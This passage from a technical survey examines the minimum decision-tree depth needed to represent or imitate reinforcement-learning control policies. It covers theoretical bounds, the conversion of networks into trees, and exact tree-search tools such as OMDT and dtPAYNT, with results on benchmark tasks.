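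Assuming a uniform distribution can understate the depth a tree needs, because a controller that balances something may spend most of its time near the line where its action switches. Suppose instead that the states are spread evenly over the band where x + y is within 0.1 of 1. The tree's mistakes lie near the line x + y = 1, so they make up a larger share of these states. By the same argument, 1% disagreement now needs depth 9 instead of 6.

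Errors near the boundary may reduce the return only slightly, however. If the teacher picks the action with the higher expected return, and those returns vary smoothly with the state, the two actions are equally good on the boundary. Suppose the return lost to a wrong push grows in proportion to the distance from the diagonal. A leaf that the diagonal crosses over a width l then loses an amount proportional to l³ instead of l², and the smallest possible total loss falls as 1/L², so each extra level divides it by four.

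| Depth | Least disagreement, states spread over the square | Least disagreement, states in the band | Least cost, relative to depth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 42% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 16% | 0.39% |
| 6 | 0.78% | 4.1% | 0.024% |
| 8 | 0.20% | 1.03% | 0.0015% |

The last column uses states spread over the whole square. It does not bound the return when the tree is in control, because the tree's errors change which states occur. It also fails if a wrong action near the boundary is disastrous, as when a car must pass an obstacle on one side or the other.

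### More state variables

An axis-parallel tree approaches a slanted boundary much more slowly when there are more variables. Let n variables lie between 0 and 1, and let the teacher push left when their sum is at most n/2. A tree can cut each of the first n − 1 variables into 2^k equal intervals, which takes k(n − 1) levels, and then test the last variable once. Within a column of width w = 2^−k, the height of the boundary varies by at most (n − 1)w, so the error is proportional to w. Halving the error this way takes n − 1 more levels, one for each variable divided into intervals.

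The square's lower bound carries over as well. Take a leaf that the boundary crosses, and shrink it to the smallest box that still contains the crossing. The crossing touches every face of this box, so the boundary leaves at least 1/n! of the box's volume on each side. (The n corners next to the lowest corner all lie on or below the boundary, and the region they cut off has 1/n! of the volume. The same holds at the highest corner.)

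Now let p be the area of the shadow that the crossing casts on a face of the cube. Because the boundary is equally tilted against every axis, p is the same for each direction, and each shadow fits inside a face of the small box. Multiplying these n inequalities shows that the box has a volume of at least p^(n/(n−1)). The shadows of all the crossings add up to a fixed total P, and the sum of the errors is smallest when the shadows are equal. Hence

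error ≥ (1/n!) · P^(n/(n−1)) · L^(−1/(n−1)).

For n = 2, this is the earlier bound, 1/(2L). Since L is at most 2^d, the error falls no faster than 2^(−d/(n−1)), so halving the error requires about n − 1 more levels. Boxes remain boxes when the axes are stretched, so the same rate holds for any flat boundary that is tilted relative to every axis.

With four variables, as in cart-pole, halving the error takes about three more levels, and reducing it tenfold takes about ten. With 50 variables, each halving takes 49 more levels. These rates are more certain than the depth needed for any particular error. For 1% error with four variables, the lower bound is only depth 4, while the grid of columns needs depth 16, and the true minimum lies between them.

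Only variables that affect the switching boundary add to the required depth. If the state has 50 variables but the boundary depends on three, each halving of the error adds two levels. An oblique tree can represent a flat boundary with a single test, regardless of the number of variables, but it loses this advantage when the boundary is curved.

### Parity

When every state variable is a single bit, a tree over n variables never needs more than n levels, because n tests are enough to check every bit. The tree needs all n levels if the teacher's action depends on parity, meaning that it takes one action when the number of ones is odd and another when it is even. If a path ends before testing some bit, the states at that leaf come in pairs that differ only in that bit, and the teacher takes different actions in the two. A leaf gives only one action, so it is wrong in exactly half of its states.

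An exact copy therefore has depth n and 2^n leaves. Any tree of depth n − 1 or less matches the teacher in exactly 50% of states, the same as a tree with no tests.

Some policies that need a deep tree for an exact copy can still be approximated well by a shallow one. For example, a policy that brakes only when all n bits are ones needs depth n, because the tree must check every bit before it brakes. A depth-0 tree that never brakes agrees with this policy in every state except one, so with 20 bits it is wrong in fewer than one state in a million. However, this high agreement does not make the tree safe if the one state it gets wrong is the emergency the brake is meant for.

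Parity is also much easier for oblique trees. The number of ones among n bits is a weighted sum of the bits, so an oblique tree can find it by binary search with depth log₂(n + 1), rounded up. For seven bits, the depth is 3 instead of 7.

### Turning a network into a tree

Many policy networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed set of positive neurons, the whole network reduces to a linear formula in the state variables. Aytekin (2022) uses this fact in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* to convert a network into an equivalent oblique tree.

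The tree first tests whether the first neuron of the first layer is positive, then the second neuron, and so on. At the end of the first layer, each branch has a known pattern of positive and zero neurons. Within a branch, the inputs to the second layer's neurons are therefore weighted sums of the state variables, so testing whether they are positive is also an oblique test. The tree has one level for every hidden neuron, and each leaf holds the linear formula for its pattern. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network.

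For a policy with discrete actions, the network usually computes one number per action and takes the action with the largest. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, add this step to the tree. Each further test compares two outputs and rules out one action, so a network with h hidden neurons and m actions has an exact oblique copy of depth at most

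h + m − 1.

An exact conversion of the policy network into a tree guarantees that the two agree in every state, and so have equal return under any starting distribution. The tree is very large if every branch is written out. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 neurons already gives 2⁶⁴ branches.

Most of those branches are impossible because their tests contradict each other. In one of Aytekin's examples, a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each approximates y = x². The full tree has depth 4 and 16 leaves, but removing the impossible branches reduces it to depth 3 and five leaves.

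The savings are large when there are few state variables. Each first-layer neuron divides the state space along a line, plane or hyperplane, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, far fewer than 2³² (about 4.3 billion). Chang and colleagues build only the branches that some state can reach, and prove that the number of nodes then grows polynomially with layer width, with an exponent proportional to the number of state variables times the number of layers. Their trees grew faster for cart-pole, which has four variables, than for mountain car, which has two. They converted all their test networks in under a minute. Verification was up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for mountain car, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole.

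The conversion gives an upper bound on depth, so a shallower tree may exist. Chang and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one hidden neuron and three actions. The neuron outputs x₁ if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the three action scores are 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output. The converted tree first tests x₁ ≤ 0 and then, if x₁ is positive, tests x₁ ≤ 0.001, so it has depth 2. But both leaves for x₁ ≤ 0.001 give the first action, so the single test x₁ ≤ 0.001 reproduces the policy with depth 1.

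Some networks need nearly the full depth. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that deep networks can divide their input into exponentially more linear pieces than shallow ones of the same size, because each layer reuses the previous layer's computations. For example, two ReLU neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that both ends land on 0 and the middle lands on 1. Repeating the fold in k layers produces a zigzag that crosses the level ½ exactly 2^k times. If the policy switches action at each crossing, a tree needs 2^k + 1 leaves and therefore depth k + 1. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, require 1,025 leaves but only depth 11.

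The example also shows why a tree can look manageable when judged by depth alone. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee prove a related result in the other direction, that M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. The leaves share the network's computations, whereas a tree must represent each leaf separately. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extend the proofs to convolutional and recurrent networks and give a faster conversion algorithm. They acknowledge that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand, so they use them to calculate how much each input matters instead of showing them to a reader.

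Aytekin's title covers networks with any activation function, but the claim is weaker for smooth functions such as tanh. These have infinitely many slopes, so a single neuron would need infinitely many branches. A finite tree can only reproduce a piecewise linear approximation of the neuron, so the copy is not exact.

### Stopping problems

The bounds so far apply to any function from states to actions. Bounds specific to control can be lower, because their proofs can use the structure of the task or the freedom to choose among several good policies.

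In *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, Ciocan and Mišić (2018) study problems in which the only decision is when to stop, such as when to exercise a financial option. They prove that, under mild conditions, a deep enough axis-parallel tree approximates an optimal policy to any desired precision. Enough depth therefore rules out the parity kind of failure for these problems, but the depth required can still be very large.

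In a stopping problem, high agreement also guarantees a high return more readily than in most control tasks. Until someone stops the system, its states evolve in the same way under every policy, so a tree's mistakes cannot lead it into unfamiliar states. Suppose that stopping earns a reward between 0 and G, and that tree and teacher disagree in a fraction ε of the states, averaged over T periods of the unstopped system. As in the general bound for imitation, the chance of any disagreement in an episode is at most Tε, but here it costs at most G. Hence

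J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ GTε.

For rewards of this kind, a tree that is close to the policy therefore has a return close to the policy's, and this can be established without running the tree to find out which states it visits.

Ciocan and Mišić also show why a tree learned from data needs a depth limit. They assume that states and rewards are bounded, and that the states are spread smoothly enough for small regions to have small probability. For any fixed maximum depth, the average reward on recorded episodes then converges to the true expected reward for all trees within that depth at once. Without a depth limit this convergence fails, because a tree can fit the recorded episodes and do badly on new ones.

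### Mazes with box-shaped obstacles

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, study an agent that moves one step at a time along the axes of an n-dimensional grid. The agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without entering any of k rectangular obstacles. They prove that some optimal policy is an oblique tree of depth O(log k + 2ⁿ), where O(·) hides a constant factor.

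In two dimensions, the construction extends the sides of all obstacles into full horizontal and vertical lines and adds the horizontal and vertical lines through the goal. These lines divide the plane into rectangles, each entirely inside or entirely outside the obstacles. The main step of the proof shows that the agent loses nothing by always heading for a corner of its current rectangle and then moving from corner to corner.

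The tree first finds the rectangle containing the agent by binary search along each axis. It then compares up to four corners of that rectangle by the agent's distance to the corner plus the distance from the corner to the goal. Inside a rectangle, the distance to each corner is linear in x and y, so three oblique tests find the best corner. In n dimensions there can be 2ⁿ corners, which accounts for the second term.

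For 100 obstacles in the plane, there are at most 201 lines in each direction. Nine binary tests per axis can find which line the agent is on or which two it is between, and three more tests compare the corners, so the tree has depth at most 21. Doubling the number of obstacles adds only about two levels. Adding dimensions increases the depth far more, since ten dimensions could require 1,023 comparisons of corners. The search along n axes takes n log k levels, not log k, but this doesn't change the asymptotic bound when n is fixed.

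The theorem guarantees that the tree achieves the optimal return, taking the fewest possible steps from every start, but not that it agrees with a given teacher. A maze often has several optimal policies, and Mansour and colleagues show two for the same maze that need trees of different depth. A teacher network might have learned the one that needs the deeper tree.

The assumptions also require each move either to be deterministic or to fail with a fixed probability and leave the agent where it was. This excludes the slippery maze, where the robot can slide into a neighbouring cell. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether a shallower tree would always suffice.

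Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that a small oblique tree is not necessarily interpretable. The maze paper's theorem is about depth, so it does not fully support the paper's title. To follow the last few tests, a reader has to compare sums of distances that include precomputed route lengths, and the tree does not show where those lengths come from.

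### A bound based on action values

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, try to bound the return lost by a tree of limited size for a general task. They assume finitely many observations and actions and a teacher that supplies action values. Each leaf groups several observations together, and the tree loses little if the same action is good for all of them. To measure this, they treat the action values of an observation as a vector and compare its direction with the average vector of its leaf. The cosine distance is 0 when the two point the same way, and ε is its average over all observations. For a single agent, their bound is

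J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ O( √( ε / (log₂(L + 1) − 1) ) · Q_max ),

where Q_max is the length of the longest action-value vector. With several agents, the bound is multiplied by their number.

A small example shows how the numerator works. Suppose a leaf contains two equally common observations, with action values (10, 9) and (9, 10). Whichever action the leaf takes, it loses 1 point on one of them, or 0.5 on average. The average of the two vectors is (9.5, 9.5), so ε is about 0.0014 and Q_max is about 13.5. The product √ε · Q_max is 0.5, the same as the actual loss.

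The division by depth is much harder to accept. Suppose 2L such observations lie in a row, the better action alternates from one to the next, and each episode is a single decision. A tree with L leaves cuts the row into at most L intervals, so it picks the worse action for at least a quarter of the observations and loses at least 0.25 points on average, however large L is. Yet ε stays below 0.006 and Q_max does not change, so the stated bound shrinks towards zero as the tree gets deeper. The bound cannot hold for trees in general unless the hidden constant grows with depth.

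The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The theorem defines L as the number of leaves, but log₂(L + 1) − 1 is the depth of a full tree with L nodes in total. When discussing the experiments, Chen and colleagues quote a version of the theorem in which the logarithm multiplies ε instead of dividing it.

A designer cannot use even the part that works, √ε · Q_max, to choose the tree's depth in advance. Its value depends on which observations the finished tree groups together, and the theorem does not give how fast ε falls as leaves are added. The quantity is more useful as a training objective, which is how Chen and colleagues use it.

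### Policies with no short description

Some tasks have a short description but no optimal policy that can be described briefly. In *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, Liberatore (2011) considers Markov decision processes whose states are settings of Boolean variables. Logic circuits specify the transitions and rewards, so a short description can cover an enormous number of states. The horizon, or number of steps, is at most polynomial in the size of the description.

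Liberatore proves that for some families of such tasks, no circuit of polynomial size represents an optimal policy unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly hard problem classes that starts with P and NP, and most complexity theorists expect its levels to be distinct. Roughly speaking, part of the state can encode an instance of a hard problem, so a policy that is optimal in every state must in effect solve every instance of that size.

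The theorem applies to trees because one can turn a tree with either axis-parallel or oblique tests into a circuit of similar size. The optimal trees for these tasks must therefore have more leaves than any polynomial in the size s of the description. A tree's depth is at least the logarithm of its number of leaves, so the depth must grow faster than any fixed multiple of log s. Short trees therefore exist for mazes but not for tasks in general.

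The theorem gives a fairly weak bound on depth, though. With v Boolean variables, an axis-parallel tree of depth v can represent every policy, and v is at most about s. The theorem rules out depths like 5 log s but still allows depths far below v. It also applies only to optimal return, so a small tree with near-optimal return may still exist for the same task.

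## Exact searches for the shallowest tree in finite models

One can show that depth 3 is enough for a task by producing a tree of depth 3 and computing its return, but showing that depth 3 is too little requires ruling out every tree of that depth. *1–2–3–Go!* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the same asymmetry for policies in general. Any single policy gives a lower bound on the best achievable value, but an upper bound is a claim about all policies. Sometimes a mathematical argument establishes such a claim, as it does for parity. For most models nobody has such an argument, so the claim can only be established by a search that covers all the trees.

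An exhaustive search is possible when the model has finitely many states, because then only finitely many thresholds make a difference. On a 4×4 Frozen Lake, each of the two coordinates has three useful thresholds, so a node has six possible tests. A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, and the agent has four actions, so there are 6⁷ × 4⁸, or about 18 billion, possible trees. An inventory problem with 100 useful thresholds and 100 possible order sizes has 10³⁰ trees of the same depth. An exact method therefore has to rule out large groups of trees without checking each one.

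### Why the problem is NP-hard

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that finding the best tree of a given shape is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof follows Hyafil and Rivest's proof for ordinary classification trees. They translate exact cover, an NP-complete puzzle, into a control task. Given 3q elements and a list of triples of them, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the triples cover every element exactly once.

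The control task is a chain of 3q + 3 states, one for each element plus three extra. Each state has its own action that leads to the next state, and all other actions lead to a dead end. A tree that reaches the goal must therefore give every state its own leaf. The tree can test whether the current state belongs to a particular triple or is one particular state. It may have depth q + 2.

The path on which every test comes out false has at most q + 2 tests, and at most one state may remain at its end. A triple test removes at most three states from this path, and a single-state test removes one. The triple tests never remove the three extra states, so the path needs at least two single-state tests, which leaves at most q triple tests. These tests can remove the required 3q + 2 of the 3q + 3 states only if no two triples overlap, so the triples form an exact cover. Conversely, any exact cover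 gives a tree of depth q + 2. With nine elements, for example, a tree of depth 5 exists exactly when three of the triples cover all nine.

In these instances, the depth grows with the number of states. If the depth is fixed, the number of trees is polynomial in the number of tests and actions, and one can compute each tree's return in polynomial time. This helps little in practice because the exponents for tests and actions are, respectively, 7 and 8 at depth 3, and 255 and 256 at depth 8.

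### dtControl copies one fixed policy

dtControl avoids the search. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, describe how it works before extending it. The program starts from a table that lists one policy's action in each state. If all states in the table have the same action, it creates a leaf. Otherwise it tries every available test, keeps the one that separates the actions most cleanly, and repeats the procedure on the two halves of the table. It never revises a test. On each of the 21 models that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, it finished in less than two seconds.

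The finished tree copies the policy exactly, so its depth is an upper bound on the minimum depth needed. The bound can be loose because the tests are chosen greedily. Suppose the right action depends on whether exactly one of x and y is large. A good tree first splits x in the middle, but both halves still contain the two actions in equal shares, so this test shows no benefit under a greedy rule.

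### OMDT puts the tree and the return into one program

Vos and Verwer write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Part of the program describes the task. For each state s and action a, the variable x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes a in s. With r(s, a) for the expected reward, the program maximises

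Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to one balance equation for each state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a).

The left side counts how often the agent leaves s. The right side adds the probability of starting in s to the discounted number of arrivals from all states s′. This part alone is a standard method for finding an unrestricted optimal policy.

The rest of the program describes a tree of fixed shape. Each node has one variable for every possible test, and exactly one of them must be 1. These choices determine a variable d for each state and node, which is 0 if the state goes left there and 1 if it goes right. Each leaf must choose exactly one action. An inequality then ties the policy to the tree. For a leaf that one reaches by going left at the root and right at the next node, it is

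(1 − d₁) + d₂ + c − 2 ≤ π(s, a),

where c is 1 if the leaf's action is a, and π(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes a in s. If s reaches this leaf and the leaf's action is a, the left side equals 1 and forces the policy to take a. In every other case the left side is 0 or less and the inequality has no effect. A last constraint, x(s, a) ≤ π(s, a)/(1 − γ), sets the frequency of all other actions to zero.

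The commercial solver Gurobi then searches by branch and bound. It first lets the whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the program easy to solve and gives an upper bound on the return of every tree. It then fixes one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, computes a new bound for each, and drops any branch whose bound is no higher than the return of the best tree found so far. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal once the gap between its return and the upper bound is below 0.01%.

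OMDT ran at depth 3 on 13 models, for up to two hours each, and was compared with VIPER at the same depth. Scores are again scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an optimal policy gets 1.

| Model | States | VIPER | OMDT | OMDT's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Proved optimal in 2 seconds |
| Frozen Lake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Proved optimal in 98 seconds |
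| Inventory | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Proved optimal in 42 minutes |
| Navigation 5×5×5 | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Proved optimal in 5 minutes |
| Exclusive-or | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Proved optimal in 50 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Proved optimal in 20 minutes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Proved optimal in 7 minutes |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | Stopped at 2 hours |
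| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | Stopped at 2 hours |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Stopped at 2 hours |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | Stopped at 2 hours |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | Stopped at 2 hours |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | Stopped at 2 hours |

Only the first two rows show that a tree of depth 3 is too shallow for an optimal return. On the 4×4 lake, the search proved that no such tree scores above 0.96, so at least four levels are needed. The 8×8 lake also needs at least four. Depth 3 is enough for the five models with a score of 1.00. Any tree of that depth with that score would have shown this without a search, because no policy can score higher. Depth 1 or 2 might also be enough for these models.

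Where OMDT ran out of time, its score is only a lower bound on what depth 3 can achieve. In tic-tac-toe this bound is too low, since VIPER found a tree of the same depth that scores 0.80. Stopping early can also make a task seem to need a deeper tree than it does. On the inventory problem, OMDT's average score was 0.37 after five minutes, but it found a depth-3 tree with the optimal return within the two-hour limit.

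### dtPAYNT solves an easier problem and checks the answer

OMDT's program contains a copy of the tree constraints for every state, so it becomes very large: the one for tic-tac-toe has 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints. Andriushchenko and colleagues built dtPAYNT to avoid solving everything at once. It works on families of trees. A family fixes the shape of the tree and gives each node a range of permitted tests and each leaf a set of permitted actions. The search starts with the family of all trees of depth k and repeats these steps:

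1. For each state, find the actions that at least one tree in the family can take there, and remove the others from the model.
2. Solve the remaining model as if each state could choose its action independently. The resulting policy is at least as good as every tree in the family.
3. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole family.
4. Otherwise, use a logic solver called Z3 to determine whether some tree in the family represents the policy exactly. If one does, it is the best tree in the family, so store it and move on.
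5. If none does, split the family in two and continue with each part.

A small example shows how this can prove a result without trying every tree. Suppose an episode is a single decision in cell 1, 2 or 3, where the correct actions are left, right and left, respectively. A wrong action loses 3 points in cell 1, 2 points in cell 2 and 1 point in cell 3. The goal is to find the best tree of depth 1, which has one threshold and two leaves.

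The unrestricted solution loses nothing, but Z3 finds no depth-1 tree for it, because one threshold allows only one change of action. The tree "left in cell 1, otherwise right" loses 1 point and becomes the best so far. dtPAYNT can now split on the action of the right-hand leaf. With right in that leaf, cell 3 always gets the wrong action, so every tree in the family loses at least 1 point and the search discards them all. With left in that leaf, the relaxed problem again has the solution left, right, left. Each of these actions occurs in some tree of the family, but no single tree has all three, so the search splits again on the action of the left-hand leaf. With left in both leaves, every tree loses 2 points. With right in the left-hand leaf, cell 1 gets the wrong action and every tree loses at least 3. The search discards both families, so 1 point is the smallest possible loss at depth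 1.

The choice of split matters because a poor one leaves the same impossible policy in both halves. When Z3 finds no tree, it returns a small set of states whose actions conflict, often involving only two state-leaf pairs. dtPAYNT then looks for two trees that differ in a single test or action and, between them, take the right action in all of these states. It splits the family at that test or action.

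The procedure finds the best tree if it has enough time, because there are finitely many trees. To find good trees early, dtPAYNT searches depths 0, 1, 2 and so on. It spends at least half of its time on the final depth, where it first tries trees that extend the best shallower one.

### Results and time limits for dtPAYNT

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran dtPAYNT and OMDT on 21 models at every depth from 1 to 8, with 20 minutes for each case. On the ten smaller models the two programs did about equally well, though OMDT found slightly better trees on two. On the eleven larger models, which had up to about 10,000 states, OMDT was not better at any depth. On three of these, dtPAYNT came within 1% of the optimum while OMDT hardly improved on a tree with a single leaf.

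Most of these searches stopped at the time limit. A tree with the same return as an unrestricted optimal policy is optimal even if the search did not finish. dtPAYNT found such trees for the inventory problem and for two models of communicating processes, csma and rabin. These trees had 2 to 16 times fewer inner nodes than dtControl's. If a tree's return is below the optimum, an unfinished search shows only that a tree of that depth can achieve at least that return.

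The result for maze-7, which has 2,039 states described by nine variables, belongs in the second group. By depth 8, the best tree found scored 0.76 and was 25 times smaller than dtControl's exact copy. Andriushchenko and colleagues count maze-7 among the models where good trees need more than eight levels. That may be true, but proving it would require a completed search at depth 8, and 20 minutes is almost certainly too short for that. The 0.76 is therefore best read as a lower bound on what a depth-8 tree can score.

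Stronger evidence supports their finding that some optimal policies fit a tree of depth 2 when STORM's own policy does not fit one of depth 5. A single depth-2 tree that represents an optimal policy proves that such policies exist. STORM's policy is fixed, so Z3 can check whether it fits a depth-5 tree without searching over policies.

On some models, an exact copy of the policy needs an enormous tree even though a tiny one is enough for the task. In a protocol called Israeli-Jalfon, processes in a ring pass tokens to random neighbours until only one token is left, and a scheduler chooses which process moves next. A version with 20 processes has about a million states. dtControl's tree for it had 393,000 inner nodes, while dtPAYNT found an optimal tree with a single leaf. Kinská and colleagues analysed a smaller version and explain that the protocol ends with one token with probability 1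 whatever the scheduler does. The choices recorded in the large tree therefore have no effect on that outcome.

However, a single leaf can do more in these experiments than in an ordinary tree. If the leaf's action is not available in some state, dtPAYNT picks one of the available actions at random. The policy can then behave differently in different states without any tests, because the available actions depend on the state. A controller that has to determine which actions are available may need a deeper tree.

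dtPAYNT can also shrink a tree that is too large for it to find from scratch. For a version of csma with 1.5 million states, dtControl's tree had depth 19 and 236 inner nodes. Andriushchenko and colleagues used dtPAYNT to replace one subtree at a time, keeping the total loss within 1%. After 30 minutes, the tree had depth 6 and 22 inner nodes. The same procedure was less effective on a model of a consensus protocol, where an hour's work reduced the depth only from 19 to 16 and the number of inner nodes from 841 to 452. Neither result is a minimum, since the procedure changes only one part of the tree at a time.

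### Newer programs give up part of the guarantee

Several programs from 2025 and 2026 handle larger models or find smaller trees, but with weaker guarantees about the minimum depth. SPOT, by Xiong and colleagues, splits OMDT's formulation into rounds. Each round fixes the estimated value of every state and searches for the tree that most improves on the previous one. Fixing the values makes the states independent of each other, so the search needs to branch only on the variables that describe the tree.

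Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to the optimum if some tree of the given size represents an optimal policy. The guarantee therefore does not cover trees that are too shallow, which a proof of minimum depth must rule out. In their experiments, they also limited each round to five minutes and let only about half of the tree's parameters change, so even a single round might not find its best tree.

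SPOT's results at depth 3 show how far an unfinished search can fall short. On firewire, a network protocol with 4,093 states, OMDT scored 0.05 after an hour and SPOT scored slightly below 0. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it reached 0.64. In the tiger and antelope game, however, the combination scored 0.65, compared with 0.84 for SPOT alone. Some of the reported percentage gains are also small in absolute terms. A 506% gain on one version of csma was a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, which is still practically no better than random play.

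*Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) presents dtNESt, a program that carries out the subtree replacement described above by alternating between dtControl and dtPAYNT. The paper reports much smaller trees on models far too large for exact methods. Because dtNESt is a local search, the depth of the tree it finds is an upper bound on the depth the task needs.

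dtControl 2+ε, from Kinská and colleagues, guarantees the return instead of the size. The user chooses a permitted loss ε. The program finds the optimal value with STORM, lists several good actions for each state where it can, and removes states in which the choice makes no difference. It then builds a tree greedily, prunes it, and checks the exact value of the result. If the loss exceeds ε, it prunes less and tries again.

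In one example, a robot crosses a hillside grid to reach a repair site, with a 10% chance of sliding south at every move. The tree that dtControl builds to copy an optimal policy exactly has 33 nodes in total, so its depth is at least 5. Removing the irrelevant states reduces the tree to 21 nodes without lowering the robot's probability of success. If that probability may fall by 0.001, a tree with 5 nodes and depth 2 is enough. The robot then goes up to the top edge, right to the far edge, and down. Nearly all of the original tree dealt with states that the robot seldom or never visits.

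Kinská and colleagues tested the program on 38 models, most of them with 40,000 to 500,000 states. With ε = 0.01, 30 of the trees had at most 15 nodes, and 18 were a single leaf. dtPAYNT solved only 15 of the 38 models in 20 minutes, and 9 of its trees were larger than the newer program's. The comparison favours the newer program somewhat, because its results are the best of 12 configurations and it can use tests taken from the model's source code, while dtPAYNT compares single variables with thresholds. It also picks an available action at random when a leaf's action is unavailable. Because so many of these standard models need only one leaf, they seem to be weak tests of how deep a tree must be.

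For models too large for any of these programs, Azeem and colleagues solve a few small versions, learn one tree from the optimal policies, and apply it to larger versions. This does not guarantee a good return in general, but for one of their examples, the minimum depth can be proved by hand for every size. In that example, an agent must pass through a row of k blocks, taking action a at the entrance of each block and action b at the exit. A tree with one test does this, while a table of the policy has 2k + 3 entries. A tree without tests fails because repeating either action keeps the agent inside a block forever, so the minimum depth is 1 for every k.

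### Testing reinforcement learning against a known minimum

When the minimum depth is known, researchers can check whether a learning algorithm finds a tree of that depth. Kohler and colleagues did this with their four-cell grid. The grid has two useful tests, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, and four actions, so there are only 2 × 4² = 32 trees of depth 1. Two of them are optimal.

Their experiment uses the iterative bounding Markov decision process, which Topin and colleagues introduced in 2021. It adds bounds on each state variable to the grid. The bounds start as wide as possible, and at each step the agent can either move or test a variable. A test such as x ≤ 1 leaves the agent where it is, narrows the bounds according to the result, and earns a fixed reward ζ. A move changes the cell and resets the bounds. A policy that depends only on the bounds works as a decision tree, in which the widest bounds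 correspond to the root, each test leads to a node below, and each move is a leaf. If ζ is between 0 and 1, the best policy of this kind is the tree of depth 1.

Kohler and colleagues first ran each of several standard algorithms 100 times for each of 100 values of ζ in this range. The most common result was a depth-0 tree, which always makes the same move. They then set ζ to 0.5 and tried many combinations of learning settings, with a million training steps per run. Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action by trial and error, found the optimal depth-1 tree in about 3% of runs. When trained instead to find an ordinary optimal policy for the grid, it succeeded in about 50% of runs. That 50% is an average over good and bad settings, whereas the earlier result of 100 successes in 100 runs used one fixed setting.

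They attribute the difference to partial observability. The policy's input must exclude the agent's actual cell, because otherwise the policy would not need to carry out any tests. With the widest bounds, the policy receives the same input in all four cells, so Q-learning assigns "go right" a single value, averaged over the cells where the agent might be. That average depends on how often the agent visits each cell, which depends on the policy, so every change to the policy changes the values that Q-learning has to learn.

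The best tree may also not be best from every cell. In the upper right corner, moving down at once is better than testing first, but the agent does not know it is there. An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best from every state, and Q-learning relies on this. Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best policy without memory in a partially observable process is NP-hard, so finding a good tree is still hard after the change of formulation.

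Two comparisons support this explanation. When the policy received both the bounds and the true cell, Q-learning again succeeded in about 50% of runs, so the additional test actions are not what makes the task hard. Kohler and colleagues also built a task in which the agent only has to classify four points and the next point is random whatever the agent does. The policy therefore cannot influence which points lie behind a given set of bounds, and the algorithms reliably found the best tree. This second comparison is less convincing alone because it also removes every delayed effect of an action, but the first keeps those effects and still restores the success rate.

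Some of the algorithms, all variants of Q-learning, used the true cell during training and only the bounds afterwards. They found an optimal depth-1 tree more often, but still not reliably. The failures weren't caused by the trees being too shallow, since trying all 32 trees of depth 1 would have found both optimal ones.

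## Depth experiments on classic control tasks

Exact searches need a model with finitely many states, so they cannot handle a pole whose angle varies continuously. For such tasks, researchers instead fit trees of increasing depth to a teacher policy's actions, let each tree control the system, and record the smallest depth at which the return is good enough. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen et al., 2023) reports depth sweeps of this kind from 1 to 10 on seven tasks.

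### The tasks

Six of the seven tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a library of standard simulated problems, and CartPole-SwingUp comes from a separate program.

| Task | What the controller has to do | State variables | Actions | Solved at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Swing the end of two linked arms above a set height, using torque at the joint between them | 6 | 3 | −100 |
| CartPole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart for 500 steps | 4 | 2 | 475 |
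| CartPole-SwingUp | Swing a hanging pole up, then balance it | 5 | 3 | 840 |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft softly between two flags | 8 | 4 | 200 |
| MountainCar | Rock a weak car back and forth until it climbs a hill | 2 | 3 | −110 |
| MountainCarContinuous | The same, with a freely variable force | 2 | Continuous | 90 |
| Pendulum | Swing an arm up and hold it upright | 3 | Continuous | −170 |

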